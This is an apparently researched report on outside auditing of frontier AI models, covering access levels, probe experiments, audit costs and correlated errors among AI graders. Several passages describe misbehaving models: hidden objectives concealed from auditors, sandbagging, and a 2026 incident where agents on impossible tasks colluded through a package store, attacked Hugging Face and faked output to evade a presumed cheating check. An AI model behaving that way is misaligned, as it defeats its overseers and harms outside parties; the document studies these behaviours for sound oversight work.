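*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things an evaluator might need, which people often conflate when they argue about "access": access to the model, information about the model, and time. It covers tests of whether a model could, for example, help someone carry out a cyberattack, not audits of whole companies. Such a test can miss a real danger or raise a false alarm.

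With black-box access, an evaluator sends the model inputs and reads its outputs. The developer's safeguards may then mask what the model can do, so an evaluator who gets a version without trained refusals will miss fewer dangers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigned to each word, and permission to train the model further on the evaluator's own examples. Further training can bring out abilities that prompting doesn't reach. The probabilities make measurements less noisy, which should reduce errors of both kinds. White-box access exposes all the internals, which gives an evaluator a better chance of finding a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a secret trigger. An evaluator who can only try prompts might never find that trigger.

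Information about the model and the developer's own tests helps an evaluator interpret results. A model may fail a dangerous task because it lacks the ability or because the developer's standing instructions forbid it, and an evaluator who has read the instructions can tell which is more likely. Full reports of the developer's tests may show that a reassuring score came from a version with its safeguards on. Context can also prevent false alarms, since a worrying result might depend on a tool that the evaluator connected to the model and that no customer will have.

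Charnock and colleagues think evaluators given one to three weeks can often find only the obvious problems. With more time, they can design tests for the particular model, fix any that break and repeat surprising results, which guards against both kinds of error. Under the EU's Code of Practice, 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, had at most a week.

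The paper combines these aspects into three access levels. Level 1 gives evaluators black-box access, including to versions without safeguards, and minimal information. Level 2 also lets them train the model further and see word probabilities, and gives them a detailed description of the developer's testing methods. Level 3 adds white-box access, details of the training data and the developer's full test reports. The time allowed hardly varies, with at least 20 working days at levels 1 and 2 and more than 20 at level 3. The paper matches the levels to three standards in the Code, from "best practice" to "more innovative" methods, but acknowledges that others may read the Code differently.

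This scheme, like the AALs, is based on published research and conversations with experts, and the authors did not measure how many dangers each level would catch. They also claim that the aspects of access don't appear to be substitutes for one another, which others can test. They think a company short of time could partly compensate with richer information, but that no amount of documentation would make a backdoor easy to find from outside.

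### Can data and computing replace access?

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far access, data and computing power can replace one another. They used small neural networks, called probes, as auditors. Each probe produced a verdict from the information available to an auditor. The researchers varied each probe's access to the audited model, the amount of data it had, and its size, which stood in for the auditor's computing power. They trained and scored probes at each combination, with 64 runs per combination. Two of the three tasks used small classifiers, which sort cases into two groups, and the third used large language models.

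| | Fairness gap | Swapped answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are a classifier's average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer report the classifier's answer to a different input? | Is a language model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 classifiers: 1,155 to train the probe, 242 to tune it, 253 to test it | 1,500 classifiers: about 1,050, 210 and 240 | Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen, with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
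| Access, from least to most | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | The same | Reply text, word probabilities, hidden layers at six depths |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per classifier | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per language model |
| Probe size | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

To compare the resources, the researchers drew level curves on a graph with access on one axis and the number of queries on the other. Each curve joins points of equal audit quality, as a contour line on a map joins points of equal height. If *P(a, n)* is the best quality any of the probes reached with access *a* and *n* queries, the level curve for quality *c* consists of all the pairs *(a, n)* for which *P(a, n) = c*.

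If a curve runs from much access and few queries to little access and many queries, an auditor can make up for less access by asking more questions. Goyal and colleagues call such resources fungible, and the curve's slope gives the exchange rate between them. If the curve runs parallel to the access axis, extra access makes no difference. The map shows only how well these particular probes did, and a better method might get more from the same resources. But the contour plots use the best of the 64 runs on the test data, which overstates the probes' performance because a real auditor wouldn't know which run to trust.

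In the fairness task, more access made little difference. The gap between the groups can range from 0 to 1, and more access reduced the average error in estimating it by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters, and larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the classifier's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

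Catching swapped answers depended on the auditor's level of access. In a swap, the auditor asks about one case and the developer returns the classifier's answer to another, chosen to flip the prediction while looking about equally confident. The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen dishonest answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes that saw only the prediction stayed at about 0.5 however many queries they had, because a yes or no doesn't reveal which input produced it. On average, adding access to the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output then raised it by 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. Even with full access, the AUROC averaged only about 0.69 across large and small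 query budgets. Going beyond about 100 queries per classifier helped little.

Probes for detecting lies needed some access to a model's hidden layers, but not much. Each language model had answered about 450 true-or-false statements several times, sometimes under instructions to deceive. Access to one hidden layer added 0.13 to the probes' average AUROC, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Thirty times as much data didn't quite make up for having no hidden layer, since the probes reached 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts alone and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, they reached 0.98. Making a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when it had 3,000 transcripts.

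Behind these averages, results differed widely between language models. Probes given only the reply text scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. Mistral was also the only model for which more data could make up for missing hidden layers. A regulator who set the required access by testing one model could therefore easily get it wrong for another.

The probes did much worse on unfamiliar lies. With all the data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 on the type they had trained on to 0.67 on new types, such as a model denying that it knows something when a user states a harmful purpose. On another new type, in which a model changes its answer under pressure, access beyond the word probabilities made the probes slightly worse. Averaged across the new types, training on more than about 560 transcripts also made them slightly worse. The researchers suspect that the probes had learned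 details specific to the training lies, perhaps including traces of the instruction to deceive. Deep access could similarly make an auditor very good at finding a known fault but no better, or even worse, at finding a new one.

Applying these figures to audits of companies would be unwise. The classifiers took five numbers as input and had 56 units in their hidden layers, whereas frontier models have billions of parameters. Goyal and colleagues could also train their probes on hundreds of classifiers whose faults they knew, but no auditor has that many similar companies with known faults to learn from. Their access scale leaves out weights, training data, documents and interviews. In the swapped-answer task, the internals were always real. A developer willing to swap answers might also fake the internals, which would be harder, but the experiment did not test this.

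The value of access probably depends on the question here too. Reading a developer's policy on model weights is like seeing only the classifier's prediction, because an auditor can't learn from policy documents, however many there are, whether somebody copied the weights without approval. But the same documents may be all an auditor needs to judge whether the developer published everything the law requires.

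### Searching for hidden faults

Auditors of a frontier model may not know what they are looking for, unlike researchers who train probes to detect lies. In a 2025 experiment closer to the auditors' position, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective and had four teams try to uncover it without being told what it was. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal and colleagues report that the team that could only query the model did not find the objective, while a team with access to its weights and training data did.

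This result, which people often cite in favour of deep access, is weak evidence because it comes from only four teams searching one model. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the team without access. The teams may also have differed in skill. And since the weights and the training data came together, we can't tell which of them helped. The game does show that skilled outsiders can find a hidden objective when they have good access.

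Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which allowed many more attempts. They made 56 models, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and trained them not to admit the behaviour when asked. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, searched each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 896 searches per set. It made ten guesses at the end of each search and succeeded if any was right.

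The agent succeeded in 35.5% of searches through ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. The tool used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, and gave the agent all the results at once. When the agent wrote such openings itself, it did no better than with conversation alone.

Tools that read or altered a model's internals helped less. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against admitting it. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. One tool that adjusted the internals to encourage honesty reduced overall success to 22.3%. Even the best tools helped little with the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger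 training against admitting their behaviour.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict the game with human teams, because the experiments gave the searchers different access. The agent in *AuditBench* had no tool for reading the training data, which may have helped the successful teams more than the weights did. Some of the tools it did have produced good clues that it ignored, couldn't separate from noise, or failed to turn into a correct guess. Human experts or a stronger model might have done better, so the results are weak evidence against white-box access in general and better evidence that access helps little when the auditor doesn't know how to use it.

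*AuditBench* does little to measure false alarms. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, and an agent allowed ten guesses could be wrong nine times and still succeed. A company's board would not rehire an auditor who raised ten suspicions if nine were baseless.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include honest models. Sandbagging means performing below one's true ability on a test, which could hide a dangerous ability. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and trained some of the honest ones to behave oddly in harmless ways. A blue team of similar size then had to identify the sandbaggers.

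In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and look for signs of deception in the models' internals. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing a sandbagger and accusing all three honest models of sandbagging. Calling every model honest would have got three right. In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models on a few correct answers. The training revealed the missed sandbagger's true ability, and the score rose to two out of five. But training sometimes improved honest models too, so a jump in performance did not prove that a model had been holding back.

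The change of method appears to have achieved what 160 hours of the earlier methods had not. But the team already knew the models well by the second phase, so the methods weren't compared on equal terms. Taylor and colleagues also caution that one blue team and ten models, including those from an easier trial game, are too few to estimate how often any method works. And the red team had trained its models specifically to fool the examiners, so these models may have been harder to catch than one that started sandbagging by accident.

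### What adds detection and what only adds weeks

A longer audit can find more, up to a point. If one copy in a hundred in the copying logs lacks an approval, a random sample of *n* entries will include at least one such copy with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is about 87% for 200 entries and 98% for 400. Checking another 400 would take the auditor another few days and add less than two percentage points. If the copy that matters never entered the log, no sample of the log will include it, and the auditor would do better to spend those days comparing the logs with the storage systems' own records or visiting the customer's datacentre.

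In the experiments, too, more of the same access sometimes added little. Extra queries stopped helping to catch swapped answers after about 100, and they never helped probes that used only predictions. Deeper layers added almost nothing to the detection of familiar lies. Auditors gained more from evidence closer to what they were examining, such as the first hidden layer, or from a method suited to the fault, such as training a suspected sandbagger when permitted. A wider variety of prompts also helped considerably and required no additional access from the developer.

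The case for giving auditors more time is weaker than the case for giving them better evidence and methods, because none of these experiments varied time alone. Charnock and colleagues are surely right that a week is too short to design and repair new tests, so a minimum of 20 working days makes sense for an evaluator who designs tests. It would help much less if the evaluator is only allowed to rerun a standard set.

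Auditors' freedom to choose what to examine probably matters too, although nobody has tested this in a controlled way. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. They would probably have learned more from one day with that model than from six more days on the same questions.

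The Illinois law entitles auditors to access to materials, but not to staff or systems. An auditor with only that access could spend a year on the weights claim and still have to take the company's word that its logs are complete.

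## What does outside verification cost a developer?

Deeper access and better methods make a check more rigorous, but the developer's staff have to arrange the access, answer questions and review the report before publication. The checker's fee can be the smallest part of the developer's expense. METR doesn't charge for assessing risk, according to its *Featured Research*, but one METR investigation in the summer of 2026 used about $400,000 worth of computing, which the developer supplied free.

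### Costs that repeat and costs that don't

The verification burden has six main parts. A developer bears some of each part only once, regardless of the number of checkers, and bears the rest again for each checker.

| Part of the burden | Paid once | Paid again for each checker |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | Little or nothing | The checker's charge, if there is one |
| Staff time | Collecting records and explaining how systems work, if the checkers accept the same file | Interviews, follow-up questions, comments on the draft report |
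| Computing | Preparing model versions and datasets | Running the checker's own tests |
| Release delay | The length of the slowest check, if all run side by side | The full length of each check, if one waits for another |
| Exposure of secrets | Building a secure room or viewing system | New people, devices and accounts with access |
| Legal work | Drafting standard terms | Negotiating exceptions, reviewing each report for secrets |

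Fees vary with the type of checker. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluators who work inside the AI company, while the nonprofits in talks with Anthropic about similar pilots would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

Engagements also vary widely in size. In early 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo Research is putting six people inside OpenAI for four months. If a specialist costs an employer $40,000 a month in pay and overheads, the first engagement would cost the evaluator about $28,000 and the second $960,000, not counting the time of the developer's own staff. The three-week engagement found several new vulnerabilities, so an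 inexpensive check can still be worthwhile.

The developer's staff time is harder to see from outside. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has given the researchers laptops, office space and access to internal tools, and encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks. The laptops cost little, but answering six researchers' questions could easily take up several hours of an engineer's week.

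Legal work recurs because each evaluator has its own terms. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, so somebody has to read each report and decide what falls into those categories. Under OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. A careful company would probably have a lawyer review every attestation.

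### Secrets in someone else's hands

A checker with access to a developer's models also becomes a target for thieves. In March 2026 a METR researcher was running some AI agents on a personal cloud server when a flaw silently switched off the server's login check. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for the key to METR's account with a model developer, and got it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that the attacker used credits over three weeks that would have cost about $600,000. The developer had given METR the credits, so it bore most of the loss. METR (2026) explains that the theft went unnoticed partly because its evaluations routinely use very large amounts of computing.

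The stolen key gave access only to models that were already public. A second flaw, in METR's website for reading test transcripts, could have been more serious. The site let visitors query a database into which somebody had accidentally loaded sensitive model data. An independent researcher reported it, and METR took the page offline and paid a reward. Other attackers had probed the same page, apparently without finding the flaw. METR found no evidence that anyone had reached sensitive information in either incident.

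The two incidents show that a developer has to rely on each evaluator's security as well as its own, and that its exposure to leaks grows with the number of evaluators, though neither shows that a developer lost a secret through an evaluator. The developer can reduce the exposure by having evaluators work on its premises and devices, but it then has to provide more desks and supervision.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

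METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which followed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, is the best public record of what a check involves. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR, spent six days at OpenAI. The report describes what they found and the terms they worked under.

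On 29 July they agreed on seven questions with OpenAI:

1. Which models took part, and were they meant for release?
2. What instructions did the agents receive?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What reasoning did they write down along the way?
5. Did they try to hide what they were doing?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the test they were taking contribute to their behaviour?

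The first six resemble questions that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

The attack began in a test called ExploitGym, in which an AI agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified vulnerability. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on it. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another through an internal store of software packages. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available.

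METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, and less to steal answers. In their written reasoning, agents expected the scorer to check their transcripts for signs of cheating, so they worked on ways to falsify the transcripts, though OpenAI had never set up such a check. About 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained commands with faked output, all small in scale.

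### Who paid, and what the extra days bought

METR took no payment, so its donors covered the investigators' time. It has not accepted funding from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers. It earns some income from a small contract with the European AI Office.

OpenAI supplied the computing, which METR roughly estimates at $400,000. Most of that was for having GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts, because most of them were very long, often millions of words or word fragments. Three investigators worked on site for six days, so the computing came to about $22,000 per person-day. At the $40,000 a month assumed above, their time on site would have cost only around $35,000. OpenAI probably spent less than $400,000, since running its own model normally costs a company less than the price it charges.

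OpenAI staff also spent time on the investigation during what METR calls an unusually busy period. Nine researchers spoke with the investigators in some depth, one helped them examine almost 19 million further entries from the package store, and others assembled datasets and checked the report for secrets. Neither company has put a value on those hours.

The visit was planned to last two days. OpenAI invited the team back for two more days, and later for another two, after the investigators pointed out gaps in the data. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they received 1,196, which OpenAI had chosen with a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. Some of these were also in the first set, so the investigators received about 1,300 different transcripts in total.

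On the third visit, the investigators corrected a basic misunderstanding. They had taken "PHASEONE", a name that kept appearing in the messages, for a stage of the agents' project, but it was an agent that had been handing out work to hundreds of others. The larger dataset also let the team check how complete its evidence was. It tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them, and concluded that it had a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the board. The additional four days were worthwhile, mainly because they came with better evidence.

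### What the short version left unknown

The investigators could not query the research model that had done most of the damage. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators also had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, but they could ask for more data, and OpenAI provided some several times.

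The agreed scope excluded many of the questions that a customer or regulator would ask. It left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, whether OpenAI's safeguards were any good, and whether its planned repairs would work. It also left out events after 13 July, when agents compromised parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators did not assess whether agents had attacked other targets through the same message board. OpenAI later reported that agents had compromised credentials on four other platforms, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

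Some of these gaps would be expensive to fill. Reading transcripts can show what agents did, but finding out why training produced such agents might require retraining models with parts of the data changed. That would add large computing costs, which the developer would probably have to pay because it owns the training system.

Working quickly also made the analysis less reliable. The AI agents that analysed the transcripts produced more than a thousand pages, made errors that the team missed for some time, and tended to describe the attackers' behaviour too charitably. They also ran on one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR found no case of the agents lying but could not rule it out. Human readers would have been more reliable, but they could not have got through the material in six days.

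OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the engagement. OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private report, and the investigators paraphrased others. METR could say publicly whether a removal mattered, and it stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report noted.

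The investigators also say they knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They say this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. This makes the assurance a little weaker, without visibly harming anyone. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI's terms. The commenter wanted the kind of access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash, and suggested making it compulsory for severe incidents. The criticism seems fair when applied to the redaction rights, although OpenAI handed over far more data than the original two-day plan called for.

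### A simple cost formula

For planning purposes, a developer's total cost can be written as

*C = P + nE + dV*

where *P* is the cost of preparation, *n* is the number of checks, *E* is the cost of each engagement, *d* is the number of days by which the checks delay a release, and *V* is the value of a day. Preparation means collecting and explaining the evidence. Engagement covers the fee, the computing, the interviews and the legal review.

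In an example with invented figures, a developer faces five separate checks and spends $2 million preparing for each and $1 million on each engagement. *P* is then $10 million and *nE* is $5 million, for a total of $15 million before any delay. If the developer instead prepares one evidence file that all five checkers accept, the file costs $3 million, because it has to cover five sets of questions. The engagements still cost $5 million, so the total falls to $8 million.

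The saving comes entirely from preparation. A sixth check would cost another $3 million without the shared file and $1 million with it. With only one checker, though, the file would raise the cost from $3 million to $4 million. If the file left something out, every checker relying on it could also miss it.

An engagement cost of $1 million is plausible for a substantial check. The computing for six days at OpenAI cost $400,000, and under the earlier assumption, pay and overheads for a team the size of Apollo's would come to nearly $1 million. The preparation figures lack comparable support.

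Delay could cost more than everything else. The imaginary developer from the discussion of the new laws had $4 billion in revenue in 2027, or about $11 million a day. Suppose a new model would raise that by a tenth. If the model is ready but the developer waits 20 working days (28 calendar days) for an external evaluation, it forgoes about $31 million in sales. If two government institutes then took the same time, one after the other, the total would be about $92 million. If all three evaluations ran at the same time, it would stay at $31 million.

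These are upper limits, because some customers would buy later and revenue is not profit. There is no delay if outsiders test the model while the company is still doing its own tests. A yearly compliance audit need not delay a release.

The formula leaves out the risk of leaks. If each checker had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking secrets worth $1 billion, the expected loss would be $1 million per checker, which would double the cost of an engagement in the example. Nobody knows the real probability, and a developer could use a pessimistic guess to justify refusing almost any access.

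### Compliance estimates and the price of a check

Audits under the Illinois law start in 2028, so any figure for their cost is still a forecast. It depends heavily on details the law leaves open, such as how many records the auditor samples and whether the auditor interviews staff. Reading the framework and a few dozen documents might take a small team a month, while an audit at AAL-2 would take several times as much work.

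California does not require an audit, so the cost of complying with its law includes almost nothing for outside verification and does not show what an audit would cost.

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. The cost of checking a recruitment tool is a poor guide to the cost of testing whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon. For frontier developers, the relevant costs come from external evaluation under the Code of Practice, which they can skip for some models, and from any investigation by the AI Office.

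An estimate for any of these laws should also exclude the cost of meeting the standard, such as the salaries of security engineers hired after an audit, but include the time existing engineers spend with the auditor.

### Scarce evaluators

Even a developer with unlimited money would have trouble finding enough people to check its work. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that the organisation struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists risk assessment as only one of the organisation's three main lines of work at the time, alongside research on AI capabilities and on monitoring.

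METR appears repeatedly in this work. From January to September 2026, it published seven assessments in partnership with developers. Four of these concerned only Anthropic. In the autumn it also took on an investigation of incidents at Anthropic, placed six researchers inside the company, and agreed to evaluate OpenAI from within.

An expert who repeats a check can't spend that time on a different one. The person who found new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring spent three weeks on the work. If a second expert spent another three weeks attacking the same systems in the same way, the fee might be modest, but another company's monitoring would go unexamined during that time. This loss doesn't appear in a developer's accounts, and it falls mostly on the public.

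Demand for evaluators could grow quickly. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments inside companies, with detailed reports at least every quarter. Six companies signed the White House accord. If each hosted six evaluators all year, they would need 36 people, or 72 with a second team at each company. Six evaluators per company may also be too few. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who argues that a team of that size "will spend most of its capacity just keeping up" with internal documents. Security firms have an interest in larger audits, but his point is consistent with what happened at OpenAI, where three people had to leave most of the reading to AI.

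One partial remedy is to use the same method at several companies. The evaluator can then design its questions once, much as a developer can prepare its evidence once. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month. Large consulting firms could supply more people, but they often have other business with the companies they would examine. Accenture, for example, runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has opposed significant commercial ties of this kind in an open letter.

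### Smaller developers

Preparation costs don't shrink in proportion to a company's revenue, so smaller developers probably bear a heavier relative burden. In the invented figures used earlier, five checks costing $15 million in total would take about 0.4% of the yearly revenue of a company that earns $4 billion. A startup with $60 million in revenue would pay 5% for a single $3 million check. Yet if the startup had spent $1.5 billion on training, the check would equal only 0.2% of that spending. A company that can raise that much money can afford an audit, even if the audit is expensive relative to its revenue.

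Staff time may be a more serious problem than money. A large developer can assign a few people to deal with auditors full time. In a small company, only one engineer may understand and maintain the system that stores the model weights, so a week of interviews could delay that engineer's other work, including security.

The evidence on this is thin because nearly all of METR's published partnerships have been with very large companies. Evaluators also choose which developers to check for free, and a nonprofit with too few staff will sensibly start with those whose models pose the greatest risk. A smaller company that needs an audit might therefore have to pay a commercial firm, while its larger competitors get some evaluations free.

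A developer that publishes its model weights can avoid some of the burden. In 2025 METR evaluated models from DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement, so neither had to provide staff time, computing or legal review. But such a test covers only the model, so it can't show how the company trains the next one or whether its staff follow its safety rules.

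## When does a second check add assurance, and when does it only add cost?

Suppose an audit misses 30% of the faults it looks for, and the developer pays for a second audit that also misses 30%. Together they will miss nothing if each finds everything the other missed, but they will still miss 30% if both miss the same faults, and then the second audit adds only cost. Most pairs of checks fall somewhere in between, and a simple model helps to show where.

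### The chance that every check misses

Suppose each check has a chance *m* of missing a fault. The simplest assumption is that misses are independent, so a miss by the first check makes a miss by the second no more likely. The chance that *n* checks all miss the fault is then *m*ⁿ. If one check misses 30% of faults, two together miss 9% and three miss 2.7%.

Now suppose that a share *c* of faults would escape every check. A copy of the model weights in a customer's datacentre would be such a fault if all the checkers worked from an access list that omitted it. For the remaining faults, let *q* be the chance that any one check misses, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* checks miss is

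*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*ⁿ

Adding checks brings *q*ⁿ closer to zero but doesn't change *c*, so the total never falls below *c*. If *c* is 15% and *q* is about 17.6%, one check misses 30% of faults, two miss about 17.6% (the match with *q* is a coincidence), and three miss about 15.5%.

Suppose there is a 5% chance of a fault that would cost the developer $1 billion, and that the developer repairs anything a check finds. Without checks, the expected loss is $50 million. Each check is worth the amount by which it reduces that loss.

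| Number of checks | Faults missed, independent | Value of the last check | Faults missed, *c* = 15% | Value of the last check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | $35 million | 30% | $35 million |
| 2 | 9% | $10.5 million | 17.6% | $6.2 million |
| 3 | 2.7% | $3.2 million | 15.5% | $1.1 million |
| 4 | 0.8% | $0.9 million | 15.1% | $0.2 million |

In the invented cost figures used earlier, another check cost $3 million, or $1 million if the checkers shared an evidence file. The second check is worth buying at either price. At $3 million, the third barely pays for itself if misses are independent, and loses nearly $2 million if they are not. The fourth is not worth even $1 million, whether or not misses are independent. But a developer counts only its own losses. If the fault would also do $9 billion of damage to other people, every value in the table is ten times as high to the public, and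 a regulator could reasonably require checks that no developer would buy.

A less reliable check can be worth more than a more reliable one if it finds more of the faults that the earlier checks miss. Suppose a third check finds only half of all faults, including half of those the first two miss. It cuts the share of faults missed from 17.6% to 8.8% and is worth $4.4 million, four times as much as a third check of the original kind.

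Auditors who have never met also tend to miss the same faults, because some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose half of all faults are hard, and each of two auditors misses 10% of the easy faults and 50% of the hard ones. Each auditor misses 30% of all faults on average. Both miss 1% of the easy faults and 25% of the hard ones, which is 13% overall, rather than the 9% expected if every fault had the same 30% chance of being missed.

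An outsider who initially sees a 5% chance of a fault should lower that estimate to about 1.6% after one clean report. A second clean report lowers it to 0.5% if misses are independent, but only to 0.9% if *c* is 15%. In the latter case, even a hundred more clean reports of the same kind could not bring it below about 0.8%.

### False alarms

Each extra check is also another chance to report a fault that isn't there. If five independent checks each raise such a false alarm 10% of the time, at least one of them will do so 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵).

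False alarms can offset much of a check's value. In the earlier example of a delayed release, each day cost the developer up to $1.1 million in sales, so a false alarm that takes a week to resolve would cost up to $7.7 million. A 10% chance of such an alarm has an expected cost of up to about $0.8 million, most of what the third check was worth when failures were shared.

The developer could decide to act only when at least two of the five checks raise an alarm. That would cut false alarms from 41% to 8%, but it would raise the share of faults missed from 0.2% to 3.1%, even if the checks miss faults independently. For some faults the developer can avoid this trade-off. An auditor who finds an unapproved copy of the weights can show it to the engineers, so a single finding is enough. A suspicion that a model is deliberately underperforming is much harder to confirm, and five auditors with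 different suspicions might leave the company knowing little more than before.

### What makes checks fail together

Checkers may work from the same incomplete documents, and may also rely on tests or samples that the company chose. A second team reading METR's first 285 transcripts from the Hugging Face attack would have had the same gaps in its evidence.

Shared training or funding can have a similar effect. Evaluators who learned their methods at the same few organisations will probably try the same attacks first. Evaluators who all depend on the developer's goodwill may soften the same bad news. Two nonprofits with the same main donor might neglect the same question because the donor isn't interested in it.

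Evaluators also increasingly rely on the same AI models to score answers and read transcripts. Another team that used the same model as METR to read the Hugging Face transcripts would probably have received the same overly charitable summaries.

### Correlated errors among AI graders

Shared failure is easier to measure among language models than among human auditors, because researchers can give hundreds of models the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

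The same researchers simulated a job market in which each employer used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers using different models, about 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had chosen at random. The figure levels off much as the formula with *c* predicts. However, some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, in which case it was correct for every model to rank them low.

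Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 short problems about whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the problems. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one problem in the set. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

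Kohli expressed the loss as an effective number of independent votes,

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

where *ρ* is the average correlation between two models' errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, this comes to 2.2 votes. No number of additional models with the same correlation could raise it above 2.6. Choosing one model from each developer didn't help, and asking the models to reason step by step made the correlation slightly worse. People disagreed about many of these problems, so some of the "errors" may have been defensible readings. But on the problems where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes.

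In the invented example with *c* at 15%, the correlation between two checks' misses is about 0.41, which is not extreme for language models. The correlation may well be higher or lower for human auditors.

Newer models are more accurate but share more of their remaining errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three models provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. If an evaluator used one of these models to grade a test and the other two to confirm the grades, their agreement would be much weaker evidence than it seemed.

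When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to a panel of six frontier models, the effective number of independent votes rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority of the three frontier models alone. A more independent checker is worth adding only if it is competent, or if someone can tell when it has noticed something the others missed.

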